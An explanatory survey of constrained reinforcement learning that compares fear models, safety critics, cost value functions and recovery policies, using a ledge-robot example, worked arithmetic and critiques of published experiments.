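# Fear Models, Safety Critics and Cost Value Functions in Constrained Reinforcement Learning

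## Catastrophes, costs and constraints: the background

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Constrained (or safe) reinforcement learning also requires the agent to keep some measure of harm below a set level. Researchers have built several kinds of learned warning signals for this purpose, including fear models, safety critics and cost value functions. Each takes a description of the agent's current situation and outputs a number that should rise as disaster gets closer. The names come from papers that use different vocabularies, so the names alone don't show whether the methods differ.

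*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) uses a cleaning robot to illustrate safe exploration, the problem that motivates all this work. The robot has to try different ways of mopping to get better at the job, but it must never try pushing the wet mop into a power socket. The paper also describes distributional shift, in which a system meets conditions unlike those it trained in. Cleaning habits learned in an office, for example, might be dangerous on a factory floor. A learned warning faces both problems, because it needs disasters to learn from and people will eventually rely on it where it has no data.

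### A robot near a ledge

A robot might collect parcels on a raised platform with a sheer drop on the right. More parcels pile up near the drop, so the robot gets more reward the further right it works.

At every moment the robot is in some *state*, here its position and speed, and takes an *action*, such as a step left or right. Its *policy* is the rule that picks an action, or assigns a probability to each action, in every state. After each action, it receives a *reward*, here one point per parcel. An *episode* lasts from the start of the shift until the shift ends or the robot falls. Murphy's overview of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), describes this loop in general form. The set-up is a Markov decision process (MDP) when the agent's observations reveal the full state of the environment and the next state depends only on the present state and action.

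Later rewards usually count for less. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a parcel ten steps away is worth about 0.35 of a parcel now; with γ = 0.99, it is worth about 0.90. The discounted sum of all rewards is the *return*. The *value function* V(s) is the return the robot can expect from state s if it follows its policy, and Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a and then follows the policy. A state with high reward can have a low value. The strip right beside the drop has the most parcels, but if the wheels slip there, the episode ends and the robot collects no more rewards.

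*Q-learning* is a way to learn the Q-values of the best policy from experience, without a map of the platform. After each step, the algorithm moves its old estimate of Q(s, a) part of the way towards a target:

target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. Suppose the robot steps right, collects three parcels and reaches a state whose best action has an estimated value of 20. With γ = 0.9, the target is 3 + 0.9 × 20 = 21. If the old estimate was 19 and the learning rate is 0.1, the new estimate is 19.2. The 20 is itself an estimate, so an error in it spreads back to every state that leads there. On large problems, a neural network replaces the table of Q-values, and the best-known version is the deep Q-network, or DQN.

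Standard Q-learning uses each experience once and throws it away. *Revisiting Prioritized Experience Replay* (2021) describes the usual remedy, a *replay buffer*, which stores experiences so the agent can learn from them many times.

Once the robot has learned to keep away from the ledge, it stops falling. If the replay buffer holds only recent experience, the old falls eventually leave it. The network then trains only on the safe middle of the platform, and its estimates for the edge can drift. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) built a very similar toy problem. A player stands on a hill, earns more the higher she stands, and dies if she goes too far to the right. A DQN quickly found a good policy, but with further training it collapsed into one that always moved right. Lipton and colleagues argued that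 a large negative reward for the fall does not cure this, because the punishment leaves the buffer together with the fall. The fear model comes from this finding, which was about the DQNs of the time.

### A budget for harm

The standard way to write down "collect parcels, but don't fall off too often" is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It takes an MDP and adds a cost c(s, a), a number that measures harm in the way that reward measures success. The problem is then:

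maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

J(π) is the expected return of policy π, J_C(π) is its expected discounted cost, E[Σ γ^t c_t], and d is the cost budget. A designer can add more costs, each with its own budget, but one is enough for a hazard such as a ledge. In *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025) trace the constrained MDP formalism to Eitan Altman's 1999 work and call it the prevalent one in recent years. *SGPC* (2026) and *CSPO* (2026), which both propose new learning algorithms, still start from the same definition.

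Cost has value functions of its own. V_C(s) is the discounted cost the agent can expect from state s under a given policy, and Q_C(s, a) is the same with the first action fixed:

V_C(s) = E[Σ γ^t c_t | s_0 = s]

Q_C(s, a) = E[Σ γ^t c_t | s_0 = s, a_0 = a]

*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) defines cost value functions by replacing reward with cost in the ordinary value functions. Most of the methods from the previous pages therefore carry over, including replay buffers and targets that contain other estimates. The cost value V_C depends on the policy as well as the state. For example, the expected cost in the last metre before the drop is high for a robot that keeps stepping right and low for one that is about to turn round.

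Cost can be anything a designer can count, such as energy or wear on the motors. For the ledge, the natural choice is 1 when the robot falls and 0 otherwise. Kushwaha and colleagues note that J_C is then essentially the (discounted) probability of failure. If we ignore the discount, a budget of d = 0.05 means at most one fall in twenty episodes.

In an invented example, a robot that works at the edge earns 100 points per episode and falls in 20% of episodes, while a robot that stays a metre back earns 70 and falls in 2%. A budget of d = 0.05 rules out the edge policy, however many points it earns. If a fixed penalty per fall replaces the budget, the better policy depends on the size of the penalty. At 100 points per fall, the edge policy scores higher, 80 against 68. At 200 points, it scores lower, 60 against 66. The switch happens at about 167 points, which nobody could work out without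 first knowing how often each policy falls. A budget lets the designer state the tolerable harm directly, rather than set a penalty and find out later how much harm results.

However, the budget limits only the average risk across episodes. A third robot could choose at random before each shift, working at the edge one time in six and staying back otherwise. It would earn 75 points on average and fall in exactly 5% of episodes, which beats the cautious policy and meets the budget, but anyone standing under the ledge on an edge day would face a 20% risk. Altman's results allow for optimal policies that randomise. Kushwaha and colleagues explain that a mix of actions can meet a budget exactly when a deterministic policy would exceed it.

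*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) formally distinguishes three kinds of constraint. A limit on expected cost is weaker than a rule that must hold at every time step. It also differs in general from a chance constraint, which requires the agent to stay inside the safe region for the entire run with probability at least 1 − δ. For some kinds of harm, only the every-step rule is adequate. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a robot arm's torque limit, since exceeding it even once can ruin the hardware, and note that engineers often enforce such limits with a mechanism outside the learner.

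### The event, the estimate and the use

Discussions of safe reinforcement learning often do not distinguish between an event the agent should avoid, a learned estimate of how near that event is, and a rule that turns the estimate into behaviour.

The *event* here is the fall, a catastrophe anyone can recognise once it has happened. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, point out that it is easy to see that a robot has fallen over or dropped an object, but much harder to specify in advance the conditions that lead to it. So they assume only an indicator that is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere. Lipton and colleagues require about the same, the ability to recognise a catastrophe after the fact. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, also use a 0/1 failure signal, and they note that an agent learning purely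 from its own experience has to fail a few times because it has no other way to learn what failure is.

The *estimate* is the number the agent assigns to states before the fall. It can be badly wrong even when a sensor reports every fall correctly. Its accuracy depends on how many falls the data contain, how far ahead it extends, and whose behaviour produced the data.

The *use* is what the agent does with the estimate. It might subtract the estimate from reward, keep its average under a budget, or refuse any action that scores too high. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) shows that the use can change while the kind of estimate stays the same. Srinivasan and colleagues use their critic to reject risky actions and to constrain how the task policy learns. *Recovery RL* uses the same kind of critic to decide when a second policy should take control. Thananjeyan and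 colleagues credit this separation of duties for a better balance between task success and safety.

When a paper reports fewer crashes, the improvement may come from a better estimate or from better use of a mediocre one, and the crash count alone doesn't show which. Since the event is nearly the same in all this work, a comparison of the devices has to examine the estimate and its use separately.

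Four devices matter most for that comparison.

- A **fear model** is a classifier that scores how likely a state is to lead to catastrophe within a fixed number of steps. In the design of Lipton and colleagues, the agent multiplies the score by a fixed weight and subtracts it from the target of its Q-learning.
- A **safety critic** is a cost value function whose cost is 1 at failure and 0 otherwise, so it estimates the discounted probability that a given policy will fail at some later point. The version of Srinivasan and colleagues scores a state together with an action, which lets the agent discard a step to the right before taking it.
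- A **recovery policy** is a separate policy that learns to bring estimated danger down. It takes control when the task policy proposes an action whose estimated danger is above a threshold.
- A **conservative critic**, the device of Bharadhwaj and colleagues, is a safety critic whose training pushes its errors towards too much alarm. The reasoning is that a false alarm costs the robot a few parcels, while a missed one can cost the robot.

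Of these, the recovery policy is the odd one out, because it is a use and needs somebody else's estimate to work.

### Is fear a new object?

The word "fear" suggests something borrowed from animals, and some authors still mean it that way. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025), for example, discusses the amygdala and the frontal lobe before introducing its own fear-inspired agent. The original fear model, however, is a function that is learned from past catastrophes and maps a state to a number between 0 and 1. This description also fits V_C when the cost is 1 at failure and the episode ends there, which raises the question of whether a fear module is a new object or a cost estimate under another name.

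The papers don't settle this question. Thananjeyan and colleagues state that their problem is a CMDP with costs restricted to 0 and 1, while Lipton and colleagues present intrinsic fear as learned reward shaping, an extra signal mixed into the reward. Srinivasan and colleagues considered a classifier but rejected it because ordinary supervised learning would capture the safety label of a single time step, whereas estimating the probability of eventual failure requires reasoning about later steps. This is a good objection to a classifier that only recognises a failure when it occurs, but a much weaker one to a fear model, whose labels already indicate whether failure follows within several steps.

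Whether a fear score is a cost estimate matters when choosing a method for the parcel robot. If it is, the designer can set a budget on it instead of searching for the right penalty, and can use the techniques that make a critic err on the side of caution. If it isn't, the designer has only the guarantees that come with fear models. The first theorem of Lipton and colleagues bounds how much reward an agent gives up by learning with fear, provided that the best policy rarely enters the danger zone, but it doesn't give a figure for how often the robot will fall. Bharadhwaj and colleagues, under assumptions of their own, bound the probability of failure after each policy update.

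If the robot is moved to a platform with the drop on the left, a fear model and a safety critic will both still produce a number for the left edge, which the robot has never visited, with no sign that the number is a guess. The critic has an additional weakness because its training target includes its own estimate for the next state. If it keeps learning on the new platform, a wrong value at the unfamiliar edge can make its values wrong for the familiar states that lead there. The two estimates can therefore fail in different ways where the robot has no data, even if they agree wherever it has plenty.

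## How a fear model learns from the steps before a catastrophe

Lipton and colleagues designed the fear model to counteract forgetting in deep Q-networks. A Q-learner that stores its values in a table doesn't have this problem. If the parcel robot falls from the strip beside the drop, the table entry for that strip goes down and stays down until the robot returns there. A deep Q-network uses the same weights to compute the value of every state, so each update from the middle of the platform also slightly shifts the values at the edge, and only new or replayed falls correct them.

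A bigger buffer may not keep catastrophes from becoming rare in the training data. Lipton and colleagues considered training the network on only the newest experience, on a trailing window of recent experience, and on a uniform sample of everything since the start. They argued that in all three cases, the states the current policy avoids eventually make up a vanishing share of the training data. Suppose the robot falls 50 times early on and then never again. After a million steps, a uniform sample of the whole history contains about one fall per 20,000 transitions, so a batch of 32 includes a fall about once in 625 updates, while a window of the last 100,000 steps contains no falls.

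A large negative reward makes each of those corrections bigger but no more frequent, while the ordinary reward keeps producing updates in the opposite direction. Parcels are more plentiful closer to the drop, so a network trained only on data from the middle of the platform tends to extrapolate that moving further right is better still. The agent drifts back towards the edge, falls, learns from the new falls to avoid it, and then repeats the cycle. Lipton and colleagues compare this to a self-driving car that has to hit a few pedestrians periodically to retain what it learned about avoiding them.

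### The danger zone

The method relies on the fact that most environments don't let an agent jump straight from safety to disaster. For example, a parked car can't be underwater a second later. The distance from a state to a catastrophe is the smallest number of transitions between them, and a state is dangerous if that distance is below the fear radius, k_r. If any state could lead to any other in one step, every state would be dangerous and the method would be useless. The method also assumes that the best policy rarely enters dangerous states.

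The training data don't quite match this definition. A state is in the danger zone if a catastrophe *could* follow within a few steps, but it is labelled dangerous only if one *did*. If a robot always stops a hand's breadth from a ledge, the states where it stops are in the danger zone, but they never get a danger label if the robot never falls. What the classifier learns therefore depends on how the agent behaved while collecting the data.

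### One pass through the algorithm

The agent has the usual Q-network and a second neural network, the fear model F, which has the same architecture except for the output layer. The agent stores experience in an ordinary replay buffer, a danger buffer and a safe buffer. The designer chooses the fear radius k_r, the fear factor λ and a phase-in length k_λ.

1. The agent takes a random action with probability ε, and otherwise the action with the highest Q-value. It stores the transition in the replay buffer.
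2. If the new state is a catastrophe, the agent copies the states just before it into the danger buffer. Otherwise, it copies older states from the episode into the safe buffer.
3. It draws a random batch from the replay buffer, computes an altered target for each transition, and moves the Q-network towards those targets.
4. It draws a second batch, half from the danger buffer with label 1 and half from the safe buffer with label 0, and trains F on it as an ordinary classifier.

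The altered target is:

target = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λ · F(s′), if the episode continues

target = r − λ, if it ends

In the earlier parcel example, the ordinary target was 21. If λ = 10 and F(s′) = 0.4, the penalty of 4 lowers it to 17. F scores the state the robot is about to enter, so the penalty falls on the action that took it there. The lower target then feeds into the values of earlier states, so the penalty spreads backwards from the danger zone just as reward does, although F itself is not recursive.

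The printed formula has no discount factor, although the standard Q-learning target in the same paper has one. This is almost certainly a slip, because without discounting, an agent that never fell would have an infinite value. The pseudocode also has a small error in how it phases in the fear factor. The factor should grow as min(λ, λt/k_λ), from 0 at the start to λ at step k_λ, but the pseudocode uses the growing factor only for final states and the full λ elsewhere. Lipton and colleagues report that they phased the factor in for all their experiments because wide fear factors trained more stably that way. This makes sense because an untrained F produces arbitrary penalties.

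The rule for final states subtracts the full λ whenever an episode ends. This is right if only catastrophes end episodes, but that condition may not hold outside the original experiments. The parcel robot's episode also ends when its shift does, so the rule would penalize the robot for finishing its shift.

The fear model F avoids the Q-network's forgetting because half of every batch comes from the danger buffer, however long ago the last fall was. Lipton and colleagues can keep every danger state because catastrophes are rare. However, the fixed half-and-half mix means F's output is no longer a plain frequency, and the permanent buffer keeps states that were dangerous only because the agent was still unskilled.

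### Which states count as safe?

The text and the pseudocode describe different ways to fill the safe buffer. In the text, the agent waits until a catastrophe occurs at turn n, then puts the last k_r states into the danger buffer and the first n − k_r into the safe buffer. In the pseudocode, at every step without a catastrophe, the agent adds to the safe buffer every state from the start of the episode up to just over k_r steps back.

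Take an episode with ten states, s0 to s9, followed by a fall, and a fear radius of 3. The two versions give these labels:

| State | Text | Pseudocode, read literally |
|---|---|---|
| s0 to s4 | safe, once each | safe, entered 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 times |
| s5 | safe | no label |
| s6 | safe | danger |
| s7 to s9 | danger | danger |

The off-by-one error at s6 hardly matters, but the repeated entries do. Over a shift of 1,000 steps without a fall, following the pseudocode literally adds the starting state 996 times and makes nearly 500,000 entries, most of them from early in the shift. States just outside the danger zone are the scarcest, though examples of them are the most useful to the classifier. A programmer would probably add only the newest qualifying state at each step, which would avoid the repeats.

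The text version has a different problem. A shift without a fall adds no labels, so both buffers stop changing once the robot stops falling. F never gets safe examples from the places that only a competent robot visits, and its scores there are extrapolated from episodes that ended in a fall. In the pseudocode version, the safe examples continue to reflect the current policy. Lipton and colleagues don't say which version they ran.

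Both versions can mislabel states in games with several lives, where a catastrophe doesn't end the episode. If the step counter runs for the whole game, the states before the first lost life go into the danger buffer when that life is lost, and later into the safe buffer as part of "the episode so far". F then trains on the same states with both labels. Restarting the counter after each lost life would prevent this.

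### What the experiments showed

Lipton and colleagues tested the method on two toy problems and three Atari games, using DQNs from 2016 to 2018. On the toy problems, both networks had one hidden layer of 128 units.

*Adventure Seeker* is the hill from the previous section. The player's position is a number between 0 and 1, each move changes it by 0.01 plus random noise of about the same size, and the reward at each turn equals the position. Going past either end is fatal. With a fear radius of 5, a fear factor of 40 and a phase-in of 1,000 steps, every fear agent stopped dying within 14 runs, while the plain DQN kept dying periodically. Five moves cover about 0.05 of the hill, so the danger zone is a thin strip at each end. This short warning is enough because the player can undo a step toward the edge by taking one step back.

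A short fear radius wasn't enough in Cart-Pole, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The pole can fall either way, and the cart can run off either side of the screen. Some runs survived for millions of steps, but others had many catastrophes. Lipton and colleagues found that in the bad runs, the fear model F gave values above zero for exactly the last five moves before a catastrophe, when the pole had already tipped too far to save. In the better runs, F often gave values between 0.1 and 0.5, and they suspected that this gradation gave the Q-network a richer signal. They settled on a radius of 20.

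A wider radius probably produces gradation because it takes in more ambiguous states. A pole that leans slightly sometimes falls within 20 steps and sometimes recovers, so similar states appear in both buffers and F gives them intermediate values. But a radius of 50 steps would put much of the parcel robot's best working area in the danger zone, and the assumption that a good policy rarely goes there would fail. The designer therefore has to know roughly how long a recovery takes, as well as how to recognise a fall.

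The three Atari games used a radius of 5 and a factor of 0.5, and each lost life counted as a catastrophe. The fear agents earned more reward in all three, but the safety results were mixed:

- In Asteroids, the fear agent also lost fewer lives.
- In Seaquest, a submarine game, it lost lives at about the same rate as the DQN. Lipton and colleagues suggested that the agent may have found a policy that trades lives for points.
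- In Freeway, a chicken scores only by getting across a busy road. Over a few thousand episodes, the randomly exploring DQN never scored, while the fear agent learned quickly.

The Seaquest result isn't surprising, because the fear factor is a fixed penalty and, as in the ledge example, doesn't limit the number of deaths. The Freeway result is impressive for exploration, but it is weak evidence about forgetting, because a DQN that has never scored has no good policy to forget. Most of the evidence for the forgetting argument comes from the two toy problems.

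Lipton and colleagues also tried replaying catastrophic states more often, without a fear model, and this did no better than the plain DQN. It should have helped if the only problem were that falls leave the buffer. They concluded, cautiously, that "the notion of a danger zone is necessary here". A plausible reason is that replaying a fall corrects only the value of the last step, and the correction still has to propagate back through the network's own estimates, whereas the fear model F marks all the preceding steps at once. However, they give no settings for this control, and they don't report a run that replays all the steps leading up to each fall without the fear penalty. That run would have shown whether the fear model helps by retaining information about past falls or by giving early warning of new ones.

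Hu, Mo and colleagues (2025) revisit the replay idea in *“Feariosity”-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Efficient Autonomous End-to-End Navigation*. They adjust how often a ground vehicle reuses each experience according to how threatening and unfamiliar it is. They report better data efficiency and higher success rates, but their system also uses fear and curiosity to constrain the policy, so the overall gain can't be credited to replay alone.

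### Fear taught by example

Lipton's agent has to experience catastrophes before it can learn to fear them. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, by Sanchez and three co-authors, tries to avoid this by using a small set of examples, prepared in advance, to warn the agent. The method is meant for environments where death ends the episode without a negative reward.

A memory-augmented neural network, which can read from an external store of encoded examples, computes the danger score. It encodes a sequence of three consecutive camera images, compares the result with its stored examples by cosine similarity (how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction), and outputs a probability that the agent is repeating the dangerous behaviour. If this probability exceeds a threshold, the agent receives a negative reward proportional to it. The agent learns with proximal policy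 optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that adjusts the policy directly.

Sanchez and colleagues trained the network on 38 examples of danger and 38 of safety. For each danger example, they started the agent in a safe spot and had it approach the fatal boundary within three actions. For each safe example, they placed the agent at random and had it take three actions in any other direction. The three-step window works much like a fear radius, but the labels come from a demonstrator, and training ends before the agent starts to explore.

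The test was Sidewalk, a task in the Miniworld 3D simulator. The agent has to walk along a pavement to a goal, and stepping into the road ends the episode. An episode lasts at most 150 steps. The results are averages over five runs of 1,000 episodes:

| Agent | Episode length | Average reward | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without fear | 115.1 ± 7.7 | 0 | goal never reached |
| PPO with fear of single images | 60.8 ± 18.5 | 0.000 | 0.028 |
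| Fear threshold 0.25 | 128.7 ± 9.1 | 0.001 | 0.057 |
| Fear threshold 0.60 | 135.4 ± 10.9 | 0.000 | 0.026 |
| Fear threshold 0.95 | 108.0 ± 6.5 | 0.001 | 0.082 |

At the two lower thresholds, the agents lasted 14 and 20 steps longer than plain PPO. At 0.95, they lasted slightly fewer steps than plain PPO. Most of these differences are small compared with the spread between runs, and only the 0.60 agent's range is entirely above plain PPO's, by a step or two. Sanchez and colleagues expected the lowest threshold to give the longest episodes, but the middle one did, though the two ranges overlap heavily.

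None of the agents solved the task. The average reward was practically zero everywhere, against 0.769 for an earlier method that had an optimal policy to guide it. The table doesn't support the abstract's claim of an agent "able to solve environments with non-descriptive terminal conditions". At best, it is evidence of some avoidance, and even that is uncertain without a count of deaths, because an agent that wanders around a harmless corner also gets long episodes.

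The second row, an older version of the idea that compares single images, is the most instructive. Its danger score never went to zero, so the agent received a small penalty at every step and did better by ending the episode quickly. Lipton's design could fail in the same way. In Adventure Seeker, a constant false alarm of 0.05 with a factor of 40 would subtract 2 points per step from a reward of at most 1, so the agent would lose at least a point every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying alive forever would be worth −100 or less, compared with about −40 for jumping off immediately. The fear agents in that experiment did stay alive, so F must have been close to zero on most of the hill. A threshold protects against this failure by removing the penalty for small false alarms.

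Sanchez and colleagues also note that PPO explores poorly, so it rarely finds the goal even when fear keeps it off the road. Another limit is that the memory network and the agent process images separately, and their representations may not match on which scenes are similar. They advise against using the method in critical infrastructure, since a badly set threshold can cause unexpected risk-taking.

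### Fear from imagined futures

Other recent fear modules are built for self-driving cars. An influential predecessor is fear-neuro-inspired reinforcement learning (FNI-RL). Nanyang Technological University in Singapore (NTU, 2024) describes FNI-RL's fear as combining anticipated negative stimuli with uncertainty. Two systems from 2026 use a similar combination but train it on quite different labels.

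Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, train a group of neural networks as a world model. Given a state and an action, each network predicts the next state and the safety cost of that single step, for instance 1 for a collision or for leaving the road and 0 otherwise. The training data are all the real transitions in the replay buffer. Fear is then:

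F = β · (predicted probability of a violation) + (1 − β) · (model uncertainty)

The weight β lies between 0 and 1. With β = 0.7, a violation probability of 0.1 and an uncertainty of 0.6 give a fear score of 0.25, most of which comes from the uncertainty. The score is therefore no longer an estimate of the chance of catastrophe, even in principle. To detect danger earlier, the system runs the world model forward for several steps and scores the simulated states. The labels mark only the violation itself, so the simulation replaces the fear radius as the source of advance warning.

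The method has no separate danger buffer, so Lipton's argument could apply to it. As collisions become rarer, the cost predictor gets fewer examples of them. Still, the new agent crashed in 13.2% of test scenarios, against 29.0% for FNI-RL and 43.8% for SAC, a standard algorithm without a fear signal. The scenarios were based on recorded Waymo traffic, with other vehicles altered to behave dangerously. But the new agent had also learned from an expert driver that took over in frightening moments during training, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the fear score.

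*Brain-SAD* (Rong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) also adds predicted collision risk to uncertainty over a short imagined future, but its collision label records whether the stored trajectory ended in a crash. An episode can run for 600 steps, or about a minute. If it ends in a crash, the calm driving in its first seconds gets the same label as the last moment before impact. In Lipton's terms, the fear radius is the whole episode. The designer no longer has to choose a radius, but the predictor has to learn from many episodes which earlier states were related to the crash. Flushing is not a problem at this scale, because the buffer holds a million entries and a training round of 150 episodes produces at most 90,000 steps.

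Rong and colleagues removed parts of the fear signal to see what each contributes to choosing between the ordinary driving policy and the emergency one. The figures are the percentages of episodes without a collision in two simulated junctions, the second of them busier:

| Fear signal | First junction | Second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Collision risk and uncertainty | 98.67 | 97.56 |
| Collision risk only | 98.44 | 96.67 |
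| Uncertainty only | 96.22 | 97.33 |
| No imagined future | 95.33 | 96.00 |

Each episode in a round of 150 accounts for 0.67 percentage points, so the complete signal saved about five episodes per round at the first junction and two at the second. At the busier junction, adding the learned collision risk to uncertainty saved roughly one episode every three rounds, too few to distinguish from chance.

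A method with "fear" in its name does not necessarily learn a danger score. *Fear Field*, by Odriozola-Olalde, Arana-Arexolaleiba and colleagues, uses the term for adaptive constraints in shielded reinforcement learning, where a separate mechanism uses a model of the environment to override unsafe actions. Sanchez and colleagues classify the 2025 journal version as needing prior knowledge of how the environment changes from one state to the next.

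Rong and colleagues also criticise FNI-RL for making fear depend on the state alone, because similar states then get similar scores whatever the car does next. The objection applies less to Lipton's design, which scores the state *after* the action and so penalises a step towards the ledge more than a step away from it. But the robot gets that score only after it has moved. To compare two actions beforehand, it would need either a model that predicts where each one leads or an estimate that takes the action as an input.

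## How a safety critic learns the probability of future failure

A safety critic takes the proposed action as an input and estimates the probability of future failure, a quantity that was defined before deep reinforcement learning. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2011; first published in 2005) defined the *risk* of a state as the probability that an agent following a given policy from there will enter an error state, which ends the episode. Episodes that end in other ways, such as at the end of a shift, do not count toward the risk.

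Geibel and Wysotzki had in mind a chemical plant that might explode if its temperature or pressure gets too high. The reward measures the plant's yield, and they thought it inappropriate to include the harm from an explosion in the same number when lives are at stake. They also pointed out that if explosions are given a large negative reward, the operator still doesn't know how likely one is.

They then showed that ordinary reinforcement learning can estimate this risk. Alongside its reward, the agent receives a second signal that is 1 on the step when it first enters an error state and 0 on every other step. The undiscounted sum of this signal over an episode is 1 if the agent failed and 0 if it didn't, so the expected sum is the probability of failure. Q-learning can estimate it like any other expected return.

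*Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2014) restates this definition of risk but then adopts a different one, in which a state's risk is 1 if it is far from everything in the agent's memory and 0 otherwise. By that measure, a harmless corner that the robot has never visited is as risky as the ledge.

### A tank that must not overflow

Geibel and Wysotzki tested their method on a simulated tank that feeds a distillation column. The column works best with a steady outflow of 0.8 from the tank, but the inflow is random, heavy at first and light later. The tank's level starts at 0.4 and must stay between 0.25 and 0.75 for 16 time steps. With average inflow, a constant outflow of 0.8 raises the level to 0.74, so a run with slightly more inflow exceeds the upper limit.

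At each step, the agent chose one of 21 outflows and lost reward according to the squared distance from 0.8. Breaking a limit ended the episode with a risk signal of 1. One version of the agent could see the tank level. Another had to commit to a fixed schedule, as did an earlier analytical solution to the same problem. The figures below are the total squared deviations from the ideal outflow, so lower is better:

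| Controller | 20% risk allowed | 10% risk allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Analytical solution, fixed schedule | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Learned, fixed schedule | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |
| Learned, sees the tank level | 0.0076 | 0.0200 |

The agent that observed the level did best, but it had information the analytical solution didn't use. Of the two fixed schedules, the learned one did better at the looser limit and worse at the tighter one. The stronger argument for learning is that it didn't have to assume linear dynamics and normally distributed inflow, as the analytical method did. Geibel and Wysotzki also tested it on a harder version with limits on two chemical concentrations, where neither assumption held. The lowest risk it could reach there was 6.2%, though they thought more information about the state would reduce it.

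The tank example also shows how this risk differs from variability in the return, which most risk-sensitive methods of the time tried to limit. With a constant outflow of 0.8, the deviation is zero in every run, so the return doesn't vary, yet the tank often overfills. Geibel and Wysotzki also tried a method designed to avoid bad returns, but changing its caution setting did not change the risk.

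### When a sum of costs is a probability

Srinivasan and colleagues write the safety critic as a recursion:

Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

I(s) is the 0/1 failure indicator, and a′ is the action the policy takes in the next state s′. To derive this, let T be the number of steps until the agent fails, and define the score as E[γ^T], where γ^T is 0 if the agent never fails. In a failure state, T is 0, so the score is 1, and the factor (1 − I(s)) is 0, which removes the term for later steps. In any other state, failure is one step further away than it is from s′, so the score is γ times the expected score of the next state and action.

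If γ is 1, γ^T is 1 whenever the agent eventually fails, however late, so the score is the probability of failure. This depends on the factor (1 − I(s)), which stops the count at the first failure. Without it, the recursion becomes the one for ordinary CMDP costs, which adds up every cost. For example, if a colleague lifts the parcel robot back onto the platform after each fall, and it falls three times in an average shift, its expected cost for the shift is 3.

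Many benchmarks use recurring costs of this kind. In the experiments in *TRACES* (Low and Kumar, 2025), each unsafe step has a cost of 1 and the budget is 25 per episode. An average cost of 25 doesn't determine the probability of failure, because it could mean 25 unsafe steps in every episode, or 100 in one episode out of four and none in the rest.

Without discounting, the critic's recursion does not determine a unique score for episodes that never end. If the robot paces around the safe middle of the platform forever, the recursion only requires each state to have the same score as the next. A score of 0 everywhere satisfies it, but so does 0.3. With any discount factor below 1, the only solution is 0. Geibel and Wysotzki's convergence conditions for the undiscounted case exclude such loops, for instance by requiring every policy to end the episode eventually.

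With discounting, the score is no longer the probability of failure, except for a failure that has already happened. Geibel and Wysotzki note that a discounted risk underestimates the real one. They also interpret 1 − γ as the chance at each step that the agent leaves the task, which makes the score the probability that it fails before leaving. An agent that doesn't fail would leave after 100 steps on average with γ = 0.99, and after about three with γ = 0.7.

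A discounted score also mixes how likely a failure is with how soon it would come. With γ = 0.9, a certain fall seven steps away scores 0.48, about the same as an even chance of a fall at the next step, which scores 0.45. *ChronoSRL* (2026) separates likelihood from delay for agents trying to reach a goal, and the same algebra applies to falls. It also shows that knowing the average delay isn't enough to undo the discount. Suppose the robot is certain to fall, and is equally likely to do so after 1 step or 21. The score is 0.50. Dividing it by 0.31, the discount for the average delay of 11 steps, gives 1.6, but the true probability is 1.

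Srinivasan and colleagues used a discount of 0.7 by default and 0.65 for their navigation task. At 0.7, a certain fall ten steps away scores 0.03. By default, they rejected actions that scored above 0.1, a threshold that a certain fall exceeds only when it is six or fewer steps away. With discounts this low, the threshold mostly limits the danger in the next few steps, although they describe it as a maximum failure probability. That may be adequate for a robot that can recover quickly, for the same reason that a short fear radius worked on the hill.

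### How one fall spreads backwards

The critic can be trained without the true probabilities. As in Q-learning, training moves Q(s, a) towards a target, the right-hand side of the recursion, which contains the critic's own estimate for the next step. This is called *bootstrapping*. Srinivasan and colleagues compute that estimate with a delayed copy of the network so that the target doesn't shift with every update.

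Suppose the robot walks through four positions, A, B, C and D, and then falls. All estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each training pass replaces every estimate with its target from the previous pass:

| Pass | A | B | C | D | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1 |

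The predicted risk of failure moves back one position per pass. A neural network makes only partial updates from random batches, so in practice it needs many more passes.

After the fall, a fear model would label all four positions and could train on them straight away. But bootstrapping also lets the critic use falls in one episode to score positions visited in another. Suppose the robot falls half the time after reaching C. On a different shift, it reaches C from a new position, X, and turns back safely. Ignoring the discount, the critic's score for C settles near 0.5, and so does its score for X, because X led to C. A fear model would label X safe, since the only shift that passed through it had no fall. It can correct this only if its network generalises from similar states or the robot returns to X and then falls.

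Bootstrapping also works with incomplete records, because each update needs only one step of data and an estimate of what follows. *General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction* (2026) applies bootstrapping to machine breakdowns, where the data often cover only part of the time from first use to failure. As in the safety critic, failure is an absorbing state, meaning the process never leaves it.

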